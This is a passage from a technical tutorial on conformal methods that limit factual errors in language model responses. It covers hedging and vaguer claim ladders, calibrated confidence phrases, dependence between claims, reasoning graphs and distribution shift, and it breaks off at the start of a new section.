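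Empty responses also help a system meet this target, since they count as a share of 0. The linear form can avoid this by pooling claims. For each response, the operator adds 1 − α for every false claim it keeps and subtracts α for every true one. If the expected total is at most zero, false claims make up at most a fraction α of all the claims users receive, and empty responses no longer help. Claims in the same response are not independent draws, so the operator can't use the binomial bound and has to treat each response's total as one observation. These totals vary much more than a single right or wrong answer. With 1,000 labelled responses of up to 30 claims each and δ = 10%, Hoeffding's margin for one threshold is about one claim per response. If the system keeps 15 claims per response on average, that margin is 6.8 percentage points, and the measured share would have to be at most about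 3% to certify a limit of 10%.

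## Hedging a claim instead of deleting it

At a 10% target, the filter in the worked example deleted the claim that Maria Holm published her first paper in 1938. The detector may have flagged the claim only because the exact year was uncertain, but the filter removed the decade too. A hedge such as "in the 1930s" would keep the decade.

A system can hedge a claim in two ways. It can make the claim less specific, for example by writing that Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky instead of in Hodgenville. Or it can keep the claim and add a degree of confidence, as in "Lincoln was probably born in Hodgenville." A judge can check the less specific claim against a reference like any other claim, because it is either true or false. A stated confidence can only be checked on average, over many claims with the same wording, because "probably" might have been the right word given the model's information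 even if Lincoln had been born elsewhere.

### A ladder of vaguer claims

A language model writes a series of increasingly vague versions of each claim, ending with no claim at all. The detector scores every version, and the system keeps the most specific one that scores above the cutoff.

| Version | Detector score |
|---|---|
| Maria Holm published a first paper in 1938. | 0.66 |
| Maria Holm published a first paper in the late 1930s. | 0.80 |
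| Maria Holm published a first paper in the 1930s. | 0.90 |
| Maria Holm published a first paper in the 20th century. | 0.99 |

With a cut of 0.63 the system gives the year, with 0.82 the decade and with 0.93 only the century.

An operator who adds ladders can't reuse those three cuts, because they come from a filter that only deletes. Suppose Holm never won any prize, and the vaguer claim "Maria Holm won a science prize" scores 0.70. With a cut of 0.63, deletion removes the original prize claim, which scored 0.40, but the ladder replaces it with the vaguer claim, which is also false. At any cut, a system with ladders shows everything that deletion would keep and adds some vaguer text, so it never makes fewer errors.

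The remedy is to label every version in the calibration responses as true or false and use the score of the highest-scoring false version as the response's safe threshold. For Holm's biography, this raises the threshold from 0.40 to at least 0.70. The rank argument then works as it does for deletion, so the limit on response-level error holds. The new cutoff is at least as high as the old one, so some claims lose detail that deletion would have kept, while others survive in a weaker form instead of being deleted.

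### Conformal Linguistic Calibration

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, build the ladder from the different answers a model gives to the same question.

1. Sample 100 answers and have a language model group those that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer and add the others, closest in meaning first. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, then 2019 joins it before 2016 does, even if 2016 came up more often.
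3. For each set of answers, have a language model write a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it. For Los Angeles and New York but not Chicago, the claim might be that the largest US city is on the coast.
4. Give the claim for the smallest set that contains at least a share λ of the 100 samples.

Adding answers by frequency alone would produce mixed sets that are hard to describe. In the third step, the writing model tends to ignore answers it can identify as wrong, so Jiang and colleagues' prompt presents the set as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken. In a check of 53 examples, a human reviewer picked the answers that fitted each claim. About 81% of the picked answers belonged to the intended set, and the reviewer picked 91% of the answers in that set.

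Because the claims don't always follow from one another, raising λ can replace a true claim with a false one. Jiang and colleagues therefore choose λ with Learn then Test, which works even if the error rate rises and falls as λ increases.

They tested the method with Llama 3 8B on the Google questions and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. On both, accuracy rose with λ and stayed within the guaranteed range. For one question about a singer's birthplace, the most common answer, Kiev, was wrong. A high λ changed it to "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", which was correct.

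On SimpleQA, Llama's vague answers were right more often than GPT-4o's precise ones, which were right 38% of the time. This comparison favors Llama, because vague answers are easier to get right. The guarantees were also loose. In the first version of the paper, the target error rates on SimpleQA ranged from 55% to 95%, so even the strictest target guaranteed only that 45% of answers would be right.

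As accuracy improved, the claims became steadily less informative. Jiang and colleagues measured how surprising each claim was given the question, and this fell on both datasets as λ rose. When they just asked Llama to make its answers vaguer, it often skipped intermediate levels of detail and answered "someone" or "something".

Sampling 100 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so they also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 3,770 of the rewrites. The new model takes a claim and a confidence level, such as "somewhat confident", and rewrites the claim in one step. On claims from biographies, which were not in its training data, requesting a higher confidence level produced a larger share of supported claims, while the original Llama followed the levels inconsistently. The fine-tuned model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level shown, but shortened a footballer's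 date of birth to just the year. The guarantee doesn't extend to these rewrites, because they didn't calibrate the new model on labelled biographies.

### How much detail survives

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows the possibilities. If N is the number of people in the database Wikidata and N_c the number who fit the claim, then

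information = 1 − log(N_c)/log(N).

Of about 12.35 million people, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so replacing the first claim with the second keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting it would keep none.

In tests with five models, the share of false claims was 21% lower with ladders than with deletion on biographies and 13% lower on general factual questions, averaged over the range of information kept. For GPT-5.2's biographies, it was 36% lower.

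In 100 blind comparisons, a panel of language model judges preferred the hedged response 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. But for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, the panel preferred the original 12 times and the hedged response 3 times. Often the two responses were about equally correct, and the original had more detail. Hedging helps most when there are many errors to soften, so today's stronger models may gain less from it on ordinary questions.

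Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a larger test, reported in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*. They applied a two-step ladder to GPT-5.4's claims, trying one vaguer version of a claim before deleting it. The evidence supported 92.3% of the 11,705 original claims. Deletion alone raised this to 98.8% and kept 10,823 claims. The ladder raised it to 98.7% and kept 11,085, which is 262 more claims, or about 2% of the original total. Withholding whole answers raised it to 98.3% but kept only 7,365 claims.

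### What "probably" has to mean

Confidence words can be calibrated in the same sense as scores. If readers take "probably" to mean 70%, then 70% of the claims marked "probably" should be true. This requires accurate probabilities and a word that different readers understand in roughly the same way.

Surveys measure what probabilities people associate with hedging phrases. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier studies into a list of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. People rate "likely" at 0.66, "very likely" at 0.85 and "almost certain" at 0.92. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses survey results to divide the confidence scale into bins and assigns a phrase to each. If the detector's scores for the claims about Holm were exact probabilities, a system could write that her first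 paper "likely" appeared in 1938 and that she "very likely" studied in Copenhagen.

Models that choose their own hedging phrases don't use them the way people do. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to include hedging phrases in its answers, then used the values people assign to those phrases as scores for telling right answers from wrong ones. On grade-school maths problems the AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing. Fitting a new value for each phrase to GPT-4o's right and wrong answers raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

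On science questions, the fitted value was 0.355 for "very likely" and 0 for "likely". Duan and colleagues present these values as probabilities, but every value they list for GPT-4o is a multiple of 1/31, which suggests that they are ranks. The result is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o orders the phrases differently from people than that only 36% of its "very likely" answers were right.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, separate the estimate from the wording. They start with a confidence μ, such as the share of 20 sampled answers that agree, and correct it with

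μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b),

where logit converts a probability to log odds, σ converts it back, and labelled answers determine w and b. The system then looks up μ′ in a list of phrases. Each entry records the average confidence that a phrase conveys and how much readers disagree about it. A language model rewrites the answer using the five closest phrases.

When the method started from agreement between samples, the gap between expressed confidence and accuracy shrank by 50% on exam questions, 59% on reading comprehension and 45% on questions that invite common misconceptions. Part of this gain was easy to get because the original answers mostly had no hedges and so sounded certain. The method also did better than asking the models to hedge by themselves. The rewriting changes only how confident the answers sound, so it doesn't make them more accurate.

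### How readers understand the words

The "readers" in that study were three small language models. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings, so they order phrases much as people do, but they may assign different numbers.

People also disagree about what these phrases mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews half a century of research in which people gave widely varying numbers for the same phrase, and negative wording made the numbers less precise. People interpreted only five expressions consistently enough for standard scales: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A system limited to these five would convey less detail than one with 115 phrases, but readers would misunderstand it less often.

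According to experiments cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. "Possibly fatal" may therefore sound more probable than "possibly itchy", even if the system uses "possibly" for the same probability in both. Stating a number avoids some of this variation, but Jiang and colleagues point out that "an 80% chance" can still be ambiguous, because it may describe how sure the model is or how often such answers are right.

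### A third action in the cost table

Chow's rule compares answering with abstaining, and hedging adds a third option. The losses below are for a single claim, with a loss of 0.30 for withholding it.

| Action | Cost if the original claim is true | Cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Assert | 0 | 1 |
| Hedge | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Withhold | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For a vaguer claim, the 0.06 is the value of the lost detail. If 40% of false claims are still false after rewriting, the average loss for a false original is 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46. For a claim marked "probably", the 0.06 is the loss when readers trust a true claim less than they should, and the 0.46 is the loss when readers rely on a false one, though less heavily than if it were stated without the hedge.

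Hedging has an expected loss of 0.06 + 0.4e, where e is the probability that the original claim is false. Each action is best in one row of the next table.

| Probability of error | Assert | Hedge | Withhold | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.30 | Assert |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Hedge |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.30 | Withhold |

The best action changes from asserting to hedging at e = 10%, and from hedging to withholding at 60%. Without the option to hedge, there would be a single cut-off at 30%. In general, if a hedge costs h when the claim is true and h + r when it is false, and withholding costs c, hedging is best for

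h/(1 − r) < e < (c − h)/r.

This range is empty unless h is below c(1 − r), which is 0.18 in the example. So hedging is never the best choice if it loses too much detail or leaves too many claims false.

The range of error probabilities that justifies hedging depends heavily on how each outcome is scored. Huang, Xu and colleagues give 1 point for a supported original claim, 0.6 for a supported vaguer one, 0 for a deletion and −1 for anything unsupported. If 40% of false claims stay false after rewriting, hedging has the highest expected score for error probabilities from 29% to 94%, and deletion does only above 94%.

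### Empty, constant and misleading hedges

A claim can be so vague that it tells the reader nothing. When asked why a friend hadn't replied after an argument, one model in Goren and colleagues' study first suggested that the friend might be upset or busy. After abstraction, its response included "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion." The usual guarantees favor such claims. For example, under the grading instructions in Jiang and colleagues' first version, "something" is a correct answer when the reference is "lion".

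Jiang and colleagues argue that their method avoids trivial answers because its accuracy stays close to the guaranteed minimum. But calibration selects a setting near that minimum whatever the claims contain, so the accuracy is weak evidence. The gradual decline in their measure of information is better evidence. In the cost table, an empty claim is worth no more than saying nothing, so h is at least c and the system should withhold the claim. Operators who report an error rate for hedged text should also report how much information the text keeps.

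Marking every claim "very likely" can be well calibrated, like giving all five claims about Maria Holm a score of 0.8, but it doesn't show the reader which one to check. Hedging everything also does worse under the cost table, because hedging a claim with a 5% chance of error has a higher cost than asserting it.

A vague claim can be true and still mislead. If a drug's daily limit is 4 grams, then the limit is also below 10 grams, but a patient who reads only the vaguer sentence may take 8. At the "confident" level, Jiang and colleagues' rewriter changed the footballer's birthday, 8 May, to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which could make a reader think of 29 February. A judge who checks only whether the reference implies the claim will accept "below 10 grams". An operator can have people label misleading versions as errors. The proof for ladders doesn't depend on what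 counts as an error, so the guarantee would then cover misleading claims too, but the cut would be stricter and the labels would cost more.

### Guarantees for hedged text

As with deletion, the limit on response-level error holds for ladders only if merging doesn't change the claims. Goren and colleagues had language models compare 500 merged responses with the claims that went into them. About 96% of the claims were fully intact, and merging had distorted 46 claims (0.2%). If each distortion fell in a different response, 9% of responses would contain one, which is nearly all of a 10% error target. An operator should therefore label the separate claims and also the merged text of a sample of responses.

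Published methods for long responses guarantee less than this limit. Goren and colleagues' theorem assumes that a new claim is exchangeable with all the calibration claims pooled together, although claims from the same response often share errors. It limits the chance that an original claim ends up as a false statement, counting withheld claims as correct. Biographies in their tests had about 50 claims each, so a 10% limit would allow an average of about five false statements per biography. Huang, Xu and colleagues use an exact binomial bound with a 10% limit, but they search many pairs of thresholds on the same data and say that the result is not a full guarantee. In their main test, only 7.7% of the claims were unsupported before any editing, so the limit made little difference.

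Adding "probably" to a false claim doesn't remove the error, so it can't help a system meet a limit on response-level error. If the judge accepted "Maria Holm possibly won a prize" as true because it was possible, a system could meet any target by adding "possibly" to every claim. Jiang and colleagues prevent this by instructing graders to mark a wrong answer as wrong even when it is hedged.

An operator can guarantee the share of true claims behind each phrase, much as Cherian and colleagues do for the reported probability of a whole response. Suppose people label 200 claims marked "very likely", each from a separate response, and find 170 true. If the responses are independent and the rule for using the phrase was fixed beforehand, an exact binomial calculation shows with 90% confidence that at least 81% of such claims are true. This is an average over prompts, and the operator still doesn't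 know whether a particular reader takes "very likely" to mean 81% or 99%.

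## When claims depend on one another

The guarantee for the phrase "very likely" used 200 claims from 200 separate responses. Claims in the same response often share a cause of error, as when a model confuses Maria Holm with another chemist. A claim can also depend on an earlier one, as the last line of a calculation does. Whole responses can resemble one another because they concern the same person or document. Each kind of dependence affects a guarantee differently.

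### Errors that occur together

Suppose a response has ten claims, each 98% likely to be true. The chance that it contains at least one error depends on whether errors cluster.

| How errors occur | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| The ten claims are all true or all false | 2% |
| In 2% of responses the model confuses the subject and gets each claim wrong half the time; other errors are independent | 11.6% |
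| All errors are independent | 18.3% |
| No response ever has two errors | 20% |

The first and last rows show the limits given earlier, which are the largest single error probability and the sum of all the error probabilities. Responses average 0.2 false claims in every row, so dependence matters only when one error spoils the whole response, not when the harm from each error simply adds to the total.

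Assuming independence gives a figure close to the worst case here because errors are rare. If each of the ten claims were only 90% likely to be true, the chance of an error would be between 10% and 100%, and independence would put it at 65%. The true chance is higher than the independent figure when an error in one claim makes errors in the others less likely. For example, a response that gives two different years for the same prize is certain to contain an error. If each year has a 50% chance of being right, assuming independence would put the chance of an error at only 75%.

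### Responses as the unit of calibration

Conformal factuality avoids the problem because it reduces each labelled response to one number, its safe threshold, which already reflects any dependence among the errors in that response. The rank argument then compares n + 1 thresholds, one per response, and requires only that the responses be exchangeable. A binomial bound is also valid if the operator marks each whole response as right or wrong and the responses are independent.

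An operator who pools the claims and treats them as independent loses this protection. Let n responses have m claims each, and let ρ be the correlation between errors in any two claims from the same response. The variance of the measured error rate is then larger than under independence by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

because each claim varies together with the m − 1 others in its response. Dividing the number of claims by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent claims that would measure the rate equally well. For 2,000 claims from 100 responses with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the effective sample size is about 300.

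Labelling more claims per response hardly increases the effective sample size. With 40 claims in each of the 100 responses, it rises only to 315, and it can never exceed 100/0.3, or about 333. Labelling 20 claims in each of 200 responses doubles it from about 300 to about 600.

Ignoring the correlation can lead an operator to approve a bad threshold. Suppose a threshold's true error rate is exactly 10%, and the operator tests the threshold on the 2,000 claims at δ = 10%. If the claims were independent, the threshold would pass about 10% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, it passes about 31% of the time.

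In real data, claims far outnumber responses. Noh and colleagues used 2,000 biographies containing 53,804 claims and 2,000 medical answers containing 33,833. Their guarantee is based on the 1,500 responses they set aside for calibration, not on the tens of thousands of claims in those responses. An operator who wants an error limit per claim can draw one claim at random from each response. This makes the sampled claims exchangeable again but leaves the other claims unused.

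### Multiplying scores as if errors were independent

MACI, the filter by Noh and colleagues, multiplies the scores of the claims it keeps. As explained earlier, its guarantee doesn't require errors to be independent. Noh and colleagues assume independence only to prove that, with perfect scores, the filter would keep as many claims as possible.

If the claims are not independent, multiplying their scores may make the filter delete more than it needs to. For example, if a response contains both "Maria Holm was Danish" and "Maria Holm came from Denmark", and each scores 0.91, the product falls to 0.83, although repeating the claim adds no risk. The filter may then delete a later claim that it could safely have kept.

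Noh and colleagues checked whether the assumption does much harm by running a second version in which the scoring models saw all the claims in a response at once. On medical answers, this changed the share of claims kept by at most four percentage points in any group, and the error rates hardly changed. They conclude that scoring claims separately is a workable approximation.

The check doesn't measure whether errors are correlated. The scoring models still gave one number per claim, and the filter multiplied these numbers. The similar error rates don't show whether errors are correlated, since calibration brings both versions to the target. A direct test would compare the product of the scores with the share of responses that are free of errors. A scorer could also estimate the chance that each claim is true given that the claims before it are true. Multiplying those numbers gives the probability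 that all the claims are true, whether or not errors are independent.

A comparison by Noh and colleagues gives the product rule some indirect support. They compared the product with an average of the scores, which doesn't rely on independence. The product kept at least as many medical claims as the average in every risk group and at every target.

### Errors later in a response

Errors may be correlated because a model generates each claim from text that includes its earlier ones. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite studies in which errors became more frequent towards the end of a text as mistakes accumulated. In their own analysis, they grouped Llama 3.1 8B's responses about obscure subjects by length and compared error rates at each relative position. The rate did not rise systematically towards the end, and detectors did not get worse there.

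The evidence for this result is weakest where accumulation seems most likely. Too few responses had more than 12 claims to allow a statistically significant comparison of detectors at any position. The researchers had also removed about a fifth of the claims because a reader could not check them without context, and those may well be the claims that depend most on earlier text.

If later claims do have more errors, a threshold set on pooled claims will be too lax for the end of a response and too strict for the beginning. A guarantee for whole responses still holds, but a detector that accounts for each claim's position could keep more true claims.

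### Claims that rest on other claims

In reasoning, a list of true statements can still be a bad answer. In one of the maths problems Mohri and Hashimoto used, the task is to find p + q from points on a straight line. GPT-4's answer begins with the steps below. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Step | Rests on steps | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The slope is −3/2. | | 0.95 |
| 2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2). | | 0.75 |
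| 3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2). | 1 and 2 | 0.90 |
| 4. Solving gives p = 8. | 3 | 0.85 |

All four steps are correct. With a cut of 0.80, the ordinary filter deletes step 2, so step 3 equates the slope with an expression that no earlier step introduces. When Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues ran the ordinary filter on this problem in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), it also deleted step 2.

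Rubin-Toles and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a response is coherently factual if a reader can deduce each claim from the claims before it, the question and a body of accepted knowledge. That body of knowledge depends on the question, since a proof that √2 is irrational can't assume that it is. Because readers differ in what they can deduce, Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave "deducible" undefined and rely on human annotators.

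The filter needs a graph of each response, with an arrow from each claim to every claim that depends on it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it depends on, directly or through other claims.

1. Split the response into claims, score them and have a language model draw the arrows.
2. For a given threshold, keep the claims that score above it, then delete every claim that has lost an ancestor.
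3. For each labelled response, start with the strictest threshold and lower it step by step. Each text contains the one before. The safe threshold is the score at which the first incoherent text appears, or 0 if none does.
4. Set the cut from the sorted safe thresholds as before, and apply it to new responses.

With a cut of 0.80, this filter keeps only step 1 of the example. It removes step 2, which scores 0.75, and therefore also step 3, which depends on step 2, and step 4, which depends on step 3. To avoid such losses, Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried replacing each claim's score with the average of its own score and the median score of the claims that depend on it. The idea is that confident conclusions are a reason to trust the step they came from. With this change, step 2 scores 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.81, and the same cut keeps all four steps.

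### Why the guarantee carries over

By the usual rank argument, a new response's safe threshold is at or below the cut with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the filter shows a text that comes before the first incoherent one, so that text is coherent. This argument holds even if the graph is wrong, because the graph only determines which texts the filter can choose from, and the labels record whether each of those texts is coherent.

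The graph affects how much the filter deletes. If the arrow from step 2 to step 3 is missing, lowering the threshold leaves only steps 1 and 3, which are incoherent without step 2. The safe threshold of this response is then 0.90, although the full four steps are coherent. Such responses raise the filter's threshold, so it deletes more true claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues prove that the chance of a coherent response is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the filter is barely stricter than necessary. This bound requires every graph to be sound and every response to contain an error. A sound graph must meet two conditions for any set of claims that includes all their ancestors. If some order makes the set coherent, every order that follows the arrows must also make it coherent. If no order makes it coherent, adding more claims must not make it coherent either.

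### Tests on reasoning problems

Rubin-Toles and colleagues used the maths problems and GPT-4 answers from the original experiments, and had GPT-4o draw the graphs. Their filter kept about 80% of claims at a target error rate of 10%, and nearly 90% at 15%. The ordinary filter had kept about 90% of claims at an error rate of 10% on these problems, when only false claims counted as errors. It missed its targets under the stricter standard.

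They also tried two simpler remedies. The first ran the ordinary filter and then deleted unsupported claims. This overshot the target, so it kept fewer claims for a given target. The second assumed that each step depended on all the steps before it. It also kept fewer claims at most targets, but it did better on a set of word problems, where the reasoning is closer to a single chain.

A coherent text may still lack the final answer. At a 10% target, 64% of the error-free texts included the correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter. But the coherent texts were more useful as a starting point. When the researchers asked GPT to complete the solutions from texts filtered at a 5% target, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% with the coherent texts, but only to 26% with texts from the ordinary filter. At a 15% target, the error rates were 14% and 19%, respectively. The samples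 were small, and the guarantee covers only the filtered text.

### Stopping before the first error

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, apply the threshold while the model is still reasoning. After each new claim, the system computes

S = learned risk of the reasoning so far + λ × number of claims,

and it stops as soon as S exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator takes labelled responses that contain errors and records S at the moment the first false claim joins. The threshold must be low enough that at most a fraction α of such moments fall at or below it. A new response can only show a false claim by passing through this moment, so the rank argument applies again.

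Wang and colleagues also require S to rise with every added claim, and they choose λ large enough to outweigh any fall in the learned risk. The exact λ would depend on every possible prompt, so they estimate it from the calibration data. The limit on false claims doesn't seem to need this condition, because the system stops at the first crossing and never resumes. The condition matters for their alternative guarantee that the output includes every true claim, because an early crossing could cut the reasoning short.

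With a target error rate of 10%, between 90% and 92% of outputs were free of false claims on three sets of questions. The system kept 35% of claims on competition maths, 27% on school maths and 25% on general knowledge. The competition maths figure is well below the 80% that Rubin-Toles and colleagues report on problems from the same source. The studies use different scores and data splits, but stopping also inherently loses claims that a filter could keep, because a filter can delete one doubtful branch and leave a later, separate one, while a system that stops loses everything after that point.

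Wang and colleagues compared their learned risk with simpler formulas, including the largest claim risk and the sum of all claim risks. If the claim risks were exact probabilities, these two would be the lower and upper limits on the chance of at least one error. At a 10% target error rate, the largest risk kept between 18% and 36% of claims, and the sum kept no more than 5%. On competition maths, the largest risk did slightly better than the learned one, keeping more claims with fewer errors. One explanation is that errors in a chain of reasoning cluster, so adding up the risks counts the same mistake many times. But the sum also produced far fewer errors than the target allowed, so it may have kept fewer claims partly because it was stricter than necessary.

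### Correcting instead of stopping

A system that detects a likely error can also ask the model to try again. Wang and colleagues tested this with three small models. With Llama 3.1 8B on school maths, their method corrected 43% of the wrong answers and made 16% of the right ones wrong. Filtering the finished reasoning first with Rubin-Toles and colleagues' method corrected 12% of the wrong answers and made 70% of the right ones wrong.

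Wang and colleagues subtract the second share from the first and describe the average difference, about 19 points, as an improvement in accuracy. But the first is a share of the answers that were initially wrong, and the second is a share of those that were initially right. With 43% corrected and 16% spoiled, accuracy rises only if the model initially got more than about 27% of the questions wrong. Rethinking could therefore lower the accuracy of a model that usually gets such problems right.

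Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, present a system that corrects scientific answers while the model is writing them. The system checks each new step against physical laws and the steps already accepted. If a step fails, the model writes a different one from the same accepted steps. On average, a problem took about two attempts and 53 seconds.

Repeated attempts give errors more chances to pass. If a checker accepts 10% of false steps and the model generates three false ones in a row, the chance that the checker accepts at least one is 27%. Mo and colleagues prove a guarantee for a filter applied to the finished reasoning. They argue that the examples remain exchangeable when a fixed rule computes the graph from each prompt and response. This argument holds if the calibration responses went through the same checks and retries as the new ones, because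 calibration then accounts for the extra chances.

Their experiments are weak evidence that the method works. At a 10% target, they report that 91.7% of outputs on a physics test were scientifically valid and that accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4. But elsewhere the paper gives GPT-4's accuracy on the same test as 43.5%. Their system ran on Doubao rather than GPT-4, and they don't report Doubao's accuracy without the method. Some versions with fewer checks were more accurate than the full system.

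### When the graph is wrong

The guarantee holds even with a wrong graph if people judge whole texts, but that takes a lot of work because each response yields many candidate texts. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore also used labels that took less work. Annotators decided whether each claim would be true if its ancestors were true, and a text counted as coherent if all its claims passed this test and none of their ancestors were missing.

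These labels are reliable only if the graph is right. If the arrow from step 2 to step 3 is missing, the text with steps 1 and 3 passes, because both steps are true and the text includes all their recorded ancestors. The filter can then show incoherent texts more often than the target allows, and the excess won't appear in the labels. An unnecessary arrow is less dangerous, since it only makes the filter delete a claim that made sense on its own.

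On the maths problems, thresholds set with the easier-to-collect labels also met their targets when people judged whole texts. The first ten graphs by GPT-4o were all sound, but with a sample that small, up to a quarter of its graphs could still be unsound, at 95% confidence. Only four of ten graphs by Llama 3.1 70B were sound. GPT-4o struggled to produce graphs for long answers, where they would be most useful. For biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained loops, because most facts about a person don't follow from one another.

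A graph can work better for filtering when it includes more dependencies than strict logic requires. In the earlier example, the filter deleted the false claim that the solutions are −7 and 7 but kept the statement that −7 and 7 add up to 0. Coherent factuality permits this because the statement is true by itself. GPT-4o often drew arrows from a false claim to the claims the model had derived from it, so the filter tended to delete them together. On ten problems, GPT-4o's graphs were more useful for filtering than ideal graphs made by hand.

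Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee also depends on the graph and its labels. Mo and colleagues report that their method draws consistent graphs for equivalent inputs 94% of the time, but a consistent method can still leave out the same arrow every time.

### Many prompts about one topic

Calibrating on whole responses doesn't help when the responses are related. Suppose an operator labels 1,000 responses, 20 about each of 50 people. If users only ever ask about these 50 people, in the same proportions, the set counts as 1,000 examples. If they ask about new people, the rank argument fails because the examples are no longer exchangeable. Each calibration response shares its subject with 19 others, while the new response shares its subject with none.

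The formula for effective sample size applies again, with people in place of responses. With a correlation of 0.5, a response is much more likely to keep a false claim if another response about the same person does. The factor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 responses are worth about 95 independent ones. At a 10% target, the true error rate would typically range from about 5% to 15% between calibration sets, instead of 8.5% to 11.6%.

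The remedy is to calibrate by cluster, treating each person as one example. The simplest way is to pick one response per person at random and ignore the other 950. A better way keeps all the labels. For each person i, let Lᵢ(t) be the fraction of that person's responses that keep a false claim at threshold t. This fraction lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so conformal risk control applies. The operator chooses the lowest t for which

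(L₁(t) + … + L₅₀(t) + 1)/51 ≤ 0.10.

The 50 fractions can add up to at most 4.1, an average error rate of 8.2%. With 1,000 unrelated responses, the measured rate could have been as high as 9.9%. A 10% target also requires at least nine people. The same minimum applies to documents, so an operator with 1,000 labelled responses about a single document can guarantee the 10% target on the next document only by withholding everything.

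The resulting limit is an average over the people asked about, not over prompts. If users ask most often about the people on whom the model does worst, they will see a higher error rate. Calibrating by topic reduces the number of examples to what the data can support, unlike merging similar groups, which Noh and colleagues tested.

### Testing many thresholds or answers

Dependence also affects methods that test many thresholds, or many answers in a batch. These tests nearly always depend on one another because they use the same calibration data.

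| Procedure | Dependence it allows between tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | any | divides δ by the number of tests |
| Fixed sequence | any | stops at the first failure, in an order chosen beforehand |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | none, or certain kinds of positive dependence | no correction |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | any | divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m for m tests |
| Benjamini-Hochberg with e-values | any | e-values are usually weaker evidence than p-values |

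Neighbouring thresholds keep almost the same claims, so their tests are nearly redundant. Bonferroni still divides the allowed error rate among all of them, so testing in a fixed sequence is better when the operator can name a sensible order.

For batches, the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps its error guarantee when the questions are independent draws. Their p-values still rise and fall together because they share a calibration set, but the procedure allows this form of positive dependence. The guarantee does not generally extend to a batch with many questions about one person. Procedures that work under any dependence require stronger evidence for each answer. In the earlier batch of 200 questions, the system could give 100 answers if their p-values were at most 0.05. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version divides that limit by 5.9, to 0.0085. With e-values, each of the 100 answers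 would need an e-value of at least 20.

If errors cluster by topic, most batches may have almost no errors and a few may have a great many, even when the limit on the false discovery rate is valid.

All of these procedures assume that each test is valid on its own, and none corrects a p-value that treats related claims as independent. Suppose an operator uses the 2,000 claims from 100 responses to test ten thresholds with Bonferroni, running each test at a level of 1%. Because the claims are correlated, a threshold with a true error rate of 10% would still pass its test about 18% of the time. The operator has to compute each p-value from independent units, either whole responses or, if responses share topics, whole topics.

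## When the questions or the model change after calibration

Calibrating on whole topics accounts for related questions, but it still assumes that future topics resemble past ones and that the system handles them the same way. Both the topics and how the system handles them can change once it is in use. A distribution shift is any difference between the calibration examples and the new cases that breaks exchangeability.

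The rank argument relies on exchangeability to make the new response's safe threshold equally likely to take any rank. Changing the questions and changing the model break that assumption in different ways.

| What changes | Example | Why exchangeability fails |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Users start asking about obscure people | The prompts come from a different distribution |
| Phrasing | Users ask for longer biographies | The prompts differ, and longer responses have more chances of a high-scoring false claim |
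| Facts | A country elects a new president | The same response to the same prompt now contains a false claim |
| Generating model | The operator switches to a newer model | The same prompt leads to different claims and errors |
| Detector | The operator retrains a probe | The new scores are on a different scale from the calibration scores |
| Attacks | Someone searches for prompts that produce convincing falsehoods | The attacker picks the prompt because the filter fails on it |

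Exchangeability fails in every row, so the new safe threshold is no longer equally likely to take each rank. But the last step of the argument still holds. If the new safe threshold is at or below the cut, the filter deletes every false claim. The true error rate is therefore the chance that a new safe threshold lies above the cut, and a shift matters only if it changes that chance.

Suppose the operator in the earlier example had calibrated only on the ten biographies of well-known people, which gave a cut of 0.52 for a 20% target. Six of the nine biographies of obscure people have a false claim above 0.52, so the error rate on those biographies would have been 67%. The cut of 0.82, calibrated on the biographies of obscure people, removes every false claim from the ten biographies of well-known people, but it also deletes more true claims than the target requires.

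### Calibrating on another model's claims

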